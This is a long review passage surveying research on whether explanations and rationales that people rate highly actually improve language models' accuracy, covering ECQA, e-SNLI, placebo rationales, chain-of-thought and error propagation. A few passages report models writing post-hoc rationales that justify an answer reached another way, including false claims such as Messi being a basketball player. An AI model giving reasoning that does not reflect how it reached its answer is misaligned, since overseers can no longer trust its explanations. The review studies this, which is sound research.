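When the gold-trained reader received the explanation-only rationales for ECQA, its accuracy was 8.5 points below the baseline but its macro-F1 was 13.6 points above it. The two scores can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right choice comes first among the five. Macro-F1 measures how well the reader labels each choice as "justify" or "refute". The F1 score for each label combines the proportion of the reader's uses of the label that were correct with the proportion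 of choices deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a reader that uses one label nearly all the time scores badly.

In this invented example, the reader labels a choice "justify" when its score is above 0.5.

| | Score without a rationale | Score with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Choice A (correct) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Choice B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Choice C | 0.65 | 0.20 |
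| Choice D | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Choice E | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Labels right | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Macro-F1 | 17% | 76% |
| Answer to the question | Right | Wrong |

Without a rationale, the reader labels all five choices as justified. Those labels are useless, but it happens to score the right choice highest and so answers the question correctly. With a rationale, it labels four of the five choices correctly but gets the question wrong because it is confident in its one mistake.

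Something like this probably happened on ECQA. Tossing a coin for each choice would give a macro-F1 of about 45% or more, so a reader at 37.8% must have chosen one label much more often than the other. It may have chosen "justify" too often, because it had trained on equal numbers of right and wrong choices, whereas each test question has four wrong choices and one right one. Generated rationales then made its labels more varied and more often correct, but also made it rank some wrong choices first.

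Accuracy is a better measure of usefulness here than macro-F1, since the task is to answer the question. Generated rationales would appear to help the ECQA reader in every condition if only macro-F1 were reported.

### e-SNLI: mostly valid text that lowers accuracy

On e-SNLI, raters found valid reasoning in 67.0% of the explanation-only generator's rationales and 68.8% of the joint generator's. The classifier's accuracy was also nearly the same with both, so we can't tell from this dataset whether ratings would identify the more useful generator. However, the classifier scored below its no-rationale baseline of 89.8% in all four conditions with generated rationales, even though raters judged about two thirds of the rationales valid.

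The high baseline is part of the reason. The classifier already labels 898 of 1,000 sentence pairs correctly, so rationales can fix only 102 answers but can spoil 898. They can spoil an answer easily because e-SNLI rationales tend to follow a template for each label, and a generator that picks the wrong template points the classifier to the wrong label. For example, "Not all fires are large" signals "neutral", and a sentence saying that someone cannot do two things at the same time signals "contradiction".

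Also, some of the baseline's success may not come from reasoning. In the corpus behind e-SNLI, the wording and length of the second sentence often reveal the label. A classifier can use these cues, and an explanation of what the sentences mean won't add to them.

### The novel-content hypothesis

Kunz and colleagues suggest that the joint generator's ECQA rationales worked as well as the ones that raters preferred because it made things up more often. Raters found new information in 21.1% of its rationales, against 12.6% for the explanation-only generator. Most of the rationales with new information (63.7%) were factually incorrect. Raters penalise false statements, and the earlier rating studies suggest that they give little credit for new information anyway, but the words in a false statement could still give a classifier useful cues. According to this hypothesis, the explanation-only generator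 is less likely to make things up because it recombines words that the reader already has.

Kunz and colleagues give the example of a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake. The answer choice being judged, "painful memories", is wrong. The explanation-only generator wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling." The joint generator wrote that anyone "in fear of being embarrassed" is called a bad person. The joint generator's sentence is off-topic, but Kunz and colleagues think "embarrassed" and "fear" could hint at alternative answers.

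They left the hypothesis to future work. The example is not very persuasive. "Painful memories is not a feeling" is a reason to reject a choice that is in fact wrong, so the more sensible rationale should also be the more useful one here. The reader also judges one choice at a time, so a hint at some other answer can help only by making the current choice look worse. The joint generator used only 4,436 different words across its ECQA rationales, compared with 7,946 for the explanation-only generator. It could still have introduced more words that were new to a particular question, but it doesn't seem to have supplied many cues.

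Another possibility is that the joint generator's wording reflects its prediction of the label, since it learned both tasks together. A classifier trained further on that wording could learn to recognise the prediction, regardless of what the sentences mean. This is consistent with the joint generator's text being slightly less useful than the other text before the further training and slightly more useful after it, though both differences are small. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models either.

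Later work supports a weaker claim, that false details often do no harm. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared passages written by language models with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, as aids to answering general-knowledge questions. Automatic checks rated the retrieved passages 97.8% factual and ChatGPT's 83.6%, but ChatGPT's passages led to more correct answers (43.4% against 36.9%). Errors mattered when they concerned what the question asked about. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", one model wrote a passage that named the right songwriter but got some minor details wrong, and the final answer was right. Another model's passage named Irving Berlin, and the final answer was wrong. Among the model-written passages, the more factual ones still led to slightly better answers (a correlation of 0.15), so these results are not evidence that false content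 helped.

### Other limits of the Kunz study

The joint generator's low ratings may partly reflect wrong predictions. When it predicted the wrong label, its explanation may have argued for that label. The raters judged explanations against the correct label, so they would have marked such an explanation down. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest generating several explanations and rating one that comes with a correct prediction.

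The gold rationales are also poor. Raters found valid reasoning in only 49.0% of those in ECQA, and their agreement was 0.18, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the two generators' rationales. This is partly because a "wrong" choice in ECQA is often only less likely than the right one, which makes it hard to refute. In a question about where Billy's overflowing toilet might be, "apartment" counts as wrong, and the gold rationale is "His toilet was not in the apartment." Generators trained on such rationales will probably copy their faults.

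The models were small even by 2022 standards. Kunz and colleagues cite work in which replacing the base version of T5 with the three-billion-parameter version raised ECQA accuracy from 41.4% to 65.9%. Tests with larger models are covered in "Experiments in which a language model reads an explanation before answering" and "Training experiments: traces people like and traces that teach".

### Sorting rationales by what they contain

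Sun and colleagues found much closer agreement between human judgment and usefulness. They sorted the CoS-E rationales by leakage and background knowledge, then gave them to T5 models trained with human rationales for either 5% or all of the training questions.

| Leaks the answer? | Adds background? | Number of rationales | Accuracy, 5% in training | Accuracy, 100% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
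| No | No | 533 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| No | Yes | 59 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Yes | No | 547 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 82 | 87.4 | 97.6 |

A reader without any rationales got 57.0% of all the questions right. Accuracy stayed at about that level with rationales that neither leaked the answer nor gave background knowledge, as a human judge would expect. Rationales that leaked the answer led to nearly perfect scores, whether or not they also gave background knowledge. Rationales that gave background knowledge without leaking the answer seem to have helped too, but there were only 59 such questions, so the 71.2% accuracy could be off by more than ten points either way.

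Sun and colleagues describe the benefit of these 59 rationales as a 47% relative improvement in accuracy, from 40.7% to 59.9%. That comparison is too generous because the 40.7% comes from a model that was trained without rationales but given them in the test. Across all CoS-E questions, adding the unfamiliar rationales lowered this model's accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on the format.

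The result was cleaner on QuaRTz, a dataset of questions such as whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement that does not give away the answer. A model that used these statements in training and testing scored 81.5%, compared with 70.9% for a model that never used them, so rationales can help a model without giving away the answer.

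Sun and colleagues also trained T5 models to generate rationales and had people compare these with the human-written ones on 120 questions. People preferred the human-written rationales, and the reader model also performed better with them.

| Style of rationale | Human-written: adds background | Generated: adds background | Reader with generated text | Reader with no rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
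| CoS-E | 45.8% | 37.5% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| ECQA | 62.6% | 41.7% | 44.6% | 57.0% |

The raters' standards depended on what they were comparing. When they saw human-written CoS-E and ECQA rationales side by side, they found background knowledge in fewer of the CoS-E ones and more of the ECQA ones than they did in this experiment. Such percentages can rank two texts shown together, but they don't measure how much knowledge either contains.

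The readers in the table had trained on generated rationales, so the mismatch that hurt Kunz's gold-trained readers can't explain their lower accuracy. When they were given human-written rationales instead, their accuracy rose to 76.7% for CoS-E and 93.4% for ECQA. They had learned to use good rationales, but the generated ones contained less useful information.

Kunz and colleagues, by contrast, found that generated ECQA rationales helped a reader with suitable training. Accuracy with generated text was almost the same in both studies, at about 46% in Kunz's and 45% in Sun's, but the baselines were 33.8% and 57.0%. Sun's reader saw all five choices together, while Kunz's judged them separately. The comparison is rough because the generators and readers were different models, but it suggests that a weak generator's rationales move a reader's accuracy towards the generator's own, which helps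 a weak reader and hurts a stronger one.

Sun and colleagues also found that models can use sentence order as a cue to the answer. ECQA rationales always discuss the right choice first. A model trained on just 5% of them, in their original order, scored 93.9% on rationales in that order and 76.7% after the researchers shuffled the sentences. A human rater would hardly count sentence order as quality, since the shuffled version gives a person the same information.

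### Judging text that changed an answer

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write up to 20 short statements of knowledge for each question. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters then read the question with each statement in turn and gave the answer in which it had the highest confidence. When asked how many shells clams have, it answered "no" without a statement and "two" after reading "Clams have a bivalve shell." The statements raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 48.2% to 58.3% on QASC, a set of school science questions. A version trained on question answering gained almost nothing on CommonsenseQA (85.2% to 85.3%).

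The researchers then took up to 50 statements from each of two datasets, choosing only those that had changed the reader's answer from wrong to right or right to wrong. Two language-processing experts judged each statement helpful, neutral or harmful, without knowing which way it had changed the answer. They called 93% of the statements that corrected an answer helpful, but only 21% of those that turned a right answer wrong.

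This is the best evidence that ratings can track usefulness, because the ratings and effects were measured on the same texts. But the design favoured agreement between them. Experts counted a statement as "helpful" if it supported the correct answer, which is close to predicting its effect on the reader. The sample also excluded statements that had no effect, even if they looked helpful.

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, used a similar design a year earlier and got nearly the opposite result. They had small language models ask themselves questions such as "What is the definition of …?" and answer them, and they also drew text from other knowledge sources. The reader model relied on whichever text most favoured one of the choices. Paid workers then judged texts that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and rated only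 40% of the ones they could understand as helpful. In a footnote, Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the others may have worked by "adding relevant lexical cues", which anticipates the hypothesis of Kunz and colleagues.

Luck is a simpler explanation, but it can't be the only one. If extra text mostly disturbs a reader, it will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, and people who call that text unhelpful are correct. The method did lower accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 34.0% to 26.9%. But if luck explained everything, the workers should have found the text least helpful on that dataset. For every source of text that they judged on both datasets, they found more of it helpful on CommonsenseQA than on PIQA, a test of physical know-how on which the method raised accuracy.

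The control conditions in the GPT-3 study give some support to the idea that lexical cues help. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested on-topic text that GPT-3 wrote to continue the question, without being asked for useful knowledge. On QASC, this text raised accuracy to 55.8%, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from the knowledge statements. On CommonsenseQA, its gain was about a third as large as theirs. Random sentences barely helped on QASC and cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 21.8%. Related text can evidently help without being an explanation. However, some of the continuations may have contained real information, and nobody rated them.

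The size of the generator may explain part of the difference between these studies. On questions about numbers, statements from the full GPT-3 raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Those from a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5.0 points, and those from versions with 1.3 billion or fewer gave no significant gain. The largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters.

Small generators can do better if researchers train them to be useful. Kunz's generators had learned only to imitate the explanations of paid workers, who were not writing for a model. In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) first trained a 0.77-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-3's statements, then rewarded it according to how far each statement moved a fixed reader towards the right answer. Its statements raised that reader's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 53.0% to 60.2% and also helped readers not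 used in training. The researchers report that the statements' effects agreed well with human judgments.

### What would reconcile the results

Most of these results make sense if a reader's accuracy depends on how much a rationale reveals about the right answer. When two sets of rationales reveal very different amounts, as human-written and generated ones do, the set with higher ratings also leads to higher accuracy. The rationales from Kunz's two generators may have revealed about equally little, although one generator's were more sensible.

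However, raters also found that the explanation-only text supported the correct label more often, by 51.3% to 32.0%, which should have helped the reader. The yes/no format may hide a difference between the two generators' failures, because "no" covers both rationales that support the wrong label and rationales that are irrelevant. If the explanation-only generator's failures were mostly plausible arguments for the wrong label, and the joint generator's were mostly nonsense that the reader learned to ignore, the two could end up equally useful. The three-way scale of helpful, neutral and harmful would show whether this happened.

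Kunz and colleagues published their ratings, so part of the test would take little work. Researchers could rate the same rationales again on the three-way scale and check how each one changed the reader's answer. To test the novel-content hypothesis, they could delete the new words from the joint generator's rationales, or replace them with new words from another question, and see whether accuracy falls. Running both tests with a weak reader and a strong one would show how much the results depend on the baseline.

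Leakage needs separate treatment because a rationale that only restates the label also raises accuracy, as Chen and colleagues point out in the REV paper. With Sun's leaking rationales, accuracy is above 96% even when the text adds no knowledge. If raters also favour text that states the right answer, ratings and accuracy will agree for a reason unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

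## Experiments in which a language model reads an explanation before answering

Most readers in the previous experiments were small models that researchers had trained to use rationales. A modern language model doesn't need this training, because researchers can put an explanation in its prompt, or have it write one itself, before it answers. In both cases, an explanation that reads well often fails to raise accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

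### Explanations of energy forecasts

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of electricity forecasts. A conventional forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. SHAP, a standard method, calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into up to six bullet points for people with no background in statistics. The same two models were also the readers, and made 2,730 judgments about 60 forecasts.

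In an earlier study by the same group, LLM judges rated explanations of this kind 4.29 out of 5 when GPT-4o wrote them and 4.66 when DeepSeek-R1 did. The experiment therefore compares usefulness with LLM ratings of quality, and it is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

There were five tasks:

- **Error size:** The reader guessed how far off the forecast was (under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or more).
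- **Placebo test:** The reader answered the same question with the right explanation, with one written for a different week, or with none.
- **Counterfactual:** The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the reader guessed whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same.
- **Transfer:** The reader saw five solved examples, with or without explanations, and then guessed the error size of a new forecast that had no explanation.
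- **Abnormal inputs:** The reader judged whether a forecast was reliable, and the researchers had corrupted the inputs of some forecasts.

The readers always saw the inputs and the SHAP values, so the comparisons show what the prose added. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common correct answer.

| Task | No explanation | With explanation | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
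| Error size | 0.417 | 0.392 | 0.483 |
| Placebo test | 0.450 | 0.479 (real), 0.458 (placebo) | 0.483 |
| Counterfactual | 0.533 | 0.579 | 0.467 |
| Transfer | 0.364 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| Abnormal inputs only | 0.300 | 0.150 | |

Only the result for abnormal inputs is statistically clear. The other differences are small, but the results don't rule out an effect. In the counterfactual task, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.79 to 2.37, so explanations might have more than doubled the odds of a right answer or cut them by about a fifth. Lukassen and colleagues also estimated the probability that each effect was too small to matter. For the explanations, these probabilities were between 13% and 45%, below the 95% they required to call an effect negligible.

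The drop in the error-size task probably comes from formatting errors. Replies that did not follow the required format counted as wrong, and these made up 13 of the 120 replies without an explanation and 38 of the 240 with one. Among the other replies, accuracy was 46.7% without an explanation and 46.5% with one.

The explanations also had little chance to help in these tasks. In the three tasks about error size, a reader that always answered "5–15%" would have done at least as well as the actual readers. The prompt for the first two may partly explain this, since it warned against defaulting to a "safe" middle answer. More importantly, the models that wrote the explanations had the same numbers as the readers and, unlike the CoS-E and ECQA writers, did not know the right answer, so they could do little more than paraphrase.

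### More acceptance or worse detection

To make the abnormal inputs, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past consumption with values that were wrong for the season. Average consumption was about 177 kWh a week, but they set it to about 51 kWh for the week before a winter forecast and about 328 kWh for the week before a summer one. They then reran the forecasting model and generated new explanations. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one.

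The explanations seem to have made the readers worse at telling good forecasts from bad. They also made the readers more willing to accept normal forecasts, 98.3% of which they called reliable, up from 95.0%. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects. In its standard form, as described in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), an observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

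Here "yes" means "reliable". A hit is a "yes" to a normal forecast, and a false alarm is a "yes" to an abnormal one. The ability to tell the two apart is called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reader that says "yes" equally often to normal and abnormal forecasts has a d′ of 0, whatever the rate. The threshold, or criterion, is minus the average of the two z values, so a lower criterion means the reader says "yes" more readily.

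| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Criterion | −1.08 | −1.58 |

The explanations mainly increased acceptance bias, the tendency to answer "reliable" whatever the truth. The criterion shifted by half a standard deviation, while d′, the measure of sensitivity, hardly changed. Lukassen and colleagues report a significant interaction, in which explanations had opposite effects on accuracy for normal and abnormal inputs. A reader that just became more likely to answer "reliable" would produce the same interaction, so the interaction isn't evidence of worse detection.

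Explanations may still have reduced detection, because the change in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.3 and the averages combine readers with very different results. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 55.0% of the abnormal forecasts without explanations and 29.2% with them, and its d′ fell from 1.41 to 1.29. GPT-4o flagged only 3 of 60 without explanations and 1 of 120 with them. It also accepted every normal forecast, which gives a hit rate of 1 and makes d′ infinite. The usual correction, given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total. With this correction, GPT-4o's d′ falls from 0.82 to 0.40, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on only four flagged forecasts.

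These readers are less reliable at catching bad forecasts whether they have become more willing to accept forecasts in general or less able to tell good ones from bad. A stricter threshold for acceptance can correct the first problem but not the second.

The instructions for writing the explanations required GPT-4o to state how much confidence the user could place in the forecast, which may have encouraged readers to accept it. In the study's sample explanation, for a normal input, GPT-4o wrote "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh. If the explanations for abnormal inputs contained similar assurances, the readers may have been following a recommendation and not just responding to fluent prose.

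In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in newer models. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, varying only the accompanying explanation.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
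| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

The average criterion moved about 0.4 towards acceptance, with no clear change in d′. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain justifications. Knowing the answer only partly protected the models. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

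Two of the 14 models went the other way. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 38.5% with a plain justification. It also accepted more right answers, so it became better at telling right from wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little. But Luna was more easily misled on a second dataset, so a capable reader can still be misled. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar division for text-only questions. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, while strong judges made some use of the reasoning but were still misled when it looked good.

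### Placebo rationales

Lukassen and colleagues used their placebo test to find out whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. Readers were about equally accurate with the right explanation, the wrong one (the placebo) and none. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the right explanation. The researchers concluded that the presence of text raises confidence, much as empty reasons satisfied people in the photocopier experiment.

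The evidence that the mere presence of an explanation raises a model's confidence is weak. Placebo explanations raised confidence by only about a tenth of a point. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with real explanations but only to 3.71 with placebos, while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with real explanations and rose to 4.09 with placebos. If mere presence were the cause, both kinds of text should have raised confidence about equally in each model.

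Much of each placebo explanation was also true, because an explanation for another week still describes the same household and forecasting model, including the model's typical error.

Cai and colleagues used placebos that fitted less well, and got the opposite result. Generic text with no content made their models slightly more likely to reject answers. A reasoning trace from a different item made all 14 models more likely to reject, and raised the rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 percentage points. The presence of text can't explain both results, since text that supports the proposed answer increases acceptance in these models and text that plainly belongs elsewhere reduces it.

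Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy directly. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model scored 16.4 percentage points lower after reading solutions to unrelated problems than when it solved the problem from scratch. More than half of its wrong answers (104 of 192) matched an answer from one of those solutions. When the model read attempted solutions to the right problem instead, it scored only 4.5 points higher than with the unrelated ones, a difference that chance could explain, and still about 12 points lower than from scratch.

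*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added French–English vocabulary to English questions for a much smaller model. Relevant vocabulary raised the score by 2.33 points, and unrelated vocabulary, used as a placebo, raised it by 2.60. Without the placebo, the gain from relevant vocabulary would have looked like evidence that the translations were useful.

A placebo can therefore raise, lower or barely change a reader's accuracy, so it can't replace the no-rationale baseline.

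### Models that write the rationale first

A model that writes a rationale before answering also reads that rationale. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested this setup with four models on three tasks. One task used invented stories about who knows whom, another used Wikipedia questions with misleading extra paragraphs, and the third was e-SNLI. The prompt contained solved examples, either with answers alone or with an explanation before each answer. The table shows accuracy without and with explanations.

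| Model | Invented stories | Wikipedia questions | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 → 29.6 | 49.7 → 52.6 | 44.0 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 → 47.1 | 49.1 → 54.1 | 43.3 → 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 69.1 → 75.6 |

Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, improved on every dataset. The largest drop was 15 points, for InstructGPT on e-SNLI. When the same model answered before explaining, it scored 59.4%, slightly higher than it did without explanations. The examples in both prompts contained explanations, so the harm seems to have come from writing one before answering. The scores varied by several points with the choice of examples, so most of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

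Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that the benefit of reasoning before answering depended heavily on the task. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with little or no gain on some datasets, including CommonsenseQA.

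To find out why written reasoning helps with mathematics, researchers had models first write a plan for each problem as a short computer program. Some models then answered straight from the plan, while others worked through it step by step. Most of the gain came from working through the steps, and little came from the plan alone. Running the program on a computer usually gave even better results. Writing seems to help a model mainly by letting it keep track of intermediate results, which are few in everyday questions such as those about hamburgers and friends.

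The benefit is hard to measure because many models reason even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On grade-school mathematics, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens (a few words), and most of these long replies contained reasoning. The researchers then forced a direct answer by writing its opening words themselves and stopping the model soon after.

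The results depended heavily on the baseline. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model running with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the baseline asked it to answer directly, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced it to. Most published comparisons only asked for a direct answer, so they probably understate both the benefits and the harms of reasoning, because a baseline that already contains some reasoning also contains some of its effects.

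However, a contaminated baseline does not explain all of the small gains. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

### Where it lowers accuracy and where it helps

The broadest evidence of harm comes from medicine. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) covers 95 models and 87 tasks based on real clinical text, in nine languages. Reasoning before answering lowered the performance of 86.3% of the models. Performance fell most in the weaker models and held up fairly well in the more capable ones. Health records are long, fragmented and noisy, and many tasks may depend more on finding the right passage than on reasoning.

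*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives exact figures for small models. This table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost by reasoning first:

| Model | Spotting anachronisms | Logic puzzles | Social judgments | Sports facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.1 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.4 | +24.2 | −1.2 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −10.4 | +3.4 | −0.4 | +7.8 |
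| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0 | +10.8 | −1.4 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +11.8 | +10.2 | −0.6 | +7.4 |

The smallest Qwen model had the only large loss, 10.4 points, while the largest Qwen model gained 11.8 points on the same task. The losses on social judgments are so small that they are better read as no benefit.

Newer models also lose accuracy on some tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did worse on a palindrome test with its reasoning mode on than with it off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on such letter-by-letter tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but did worse on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. According to *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), reasoning has little effect on tasks that mostly require seeing what is in an image, and can make models worse at them.

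*BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking had mixed effects on a test of common sense. It helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further deliberation led the model to abandon it.

On average, reasoning before answering improves accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two open models on 25 varied tasks. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46% to 69% and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 77%, although the effects varied and some scores fell. In *WearableQA* (2026), a test of questions about health-tracker data, Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points from reasoning, while open models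 gained only two or three on average.

Some reported benefits are too large to take at face value. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on mathematics without reasoning and 96% with it. Without reasoning, the model also scored 3% at labeling text as positive or negative. The researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model cannot answer without reasoning. But a model that lacked the ability would still get about half the labels right by guessing, so most of Kimi-K2.5's replies probably contained no usable answer.

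Most of the measured losses come from small or mid-sized open models, and in the clinical study the more capable models had smaller losses. Large losses may be rare in the strongest models, but this is getting harder for outsiders to test. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### How an early error spreads

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and everything the model has written so far. A statement in the middle of a rationale therefore becomes part of the input for the rest. Writing helps with arithmetic because the model can build on correct intermediate results, but it can also build on incorrect ones.

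*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) contains an example from logic in which a model drops a pair of parentheses early on. A simplified version shows the effect:

1. The model has to evaluate "not (False or True)".
2. It copies this as "not False or True", without the parentheses.
3. It correctly works out that "not False" is True.
4. It correctly works out that "True or True" is True.
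5. It answers "True", but the right answer is "False".

The second step contains a small copying error. Every later step follows correctly from the line before it, so someone checking the steps one at a time would find only that error.

Longer rationales leave more room for errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls as errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and no error is repaired, a 20-step rationale is entirely right 82% of the time and a 100-step rationale only 37%. Models do repair errors, so the real decline is slower.

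Researchers can test whether an error causes later ones by inserting it themselves. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers slightly altered a model's correct conclusion and put it back as the first step of the reasoning. Final accuracy dropped substantially. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts a model's reactions to an inserted error into three types. In one example, the researchers replace a correct step about mitochondria with the claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. The model may ignore the claim and go on reasoning about mitochondria, explicitly correct it, or accept it and choose the wrong answer.

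Late errors can reduce accuracy more than early ones. In tests on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports a 14.64% drop in accuracy after a wrong number in the second of four steps and a 51.69% drop after a wrong number in the last. The model has more text in which to recover from an early error, and a wrong number in the last step is often the wrong answer itself. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines errors that a small reasoning model made by itself on competition mathematics. These errors often began early and grew through steps that were coherent with each other, but the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the point where the error began.

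A model's own mistakes can also make it more error-prone in general. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a long, repetitive task in which models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones, and fewer when researchers showed them less of that history. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises this work, the effect disappears when models use a thinking mode. That fits the earlier finding by von Recum's group that reasoning models usually recover from inserted nonsense.

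The answer a model favours can also influence the rationale it writes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it leaned towards "yes" on a question about sports before it had written anything. The model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that this false claim supported. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that models answering questions about what other people believe often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them.

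Both routes produce coherent text. One of Ye and Durrett's Wikipedia questions was how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT's explanation named the right manga but gave it the chapter count of another manga in the passage, and the model answered 64. Across these questions, 91.2% of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers, but only 62.0% of the answers were right. A rater who checked whether each explanation supported the answer would have approved nearly all the explanations.

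Checking the facts in the explanations was much more informative. In the invented stories, where software could compare each explanation with the text, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers and took the first whose explanation was factually correct. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanations were useful because a false one was usually a sign of a wrong answer. They hadn't helped the model reason, since it produced each answer before the explanation.

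## Training experiments: traces people like and traces that teach

In the experiments so far, the reader model had a rationale in its input when it answered. Rationales can also serve as training data. In distillation, researchers collect reasoning traces from a large model, the teacher, and use them to train a smaller model, the student.

Each training example contains a question, a trace and the correct answer. The student sees the question and predicts the trace and answer one token at a time, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the right token more probable. At test time, the student gets a new question and writes its own trace before answering, so the teacher's text can help only through what the student has learned from it.

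The baseline should also change, to a copy of the student trained on the same questions and answers but without traces. Comparing with the untrained student isn't enough, because training on answers alone can raise accuracy, from 6% to 60% in one of the experiments below.

### Four kinds of trace for the same questions

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces people find easiest to follow are also the best training material. A shorter companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), covers the ratings in more detail.

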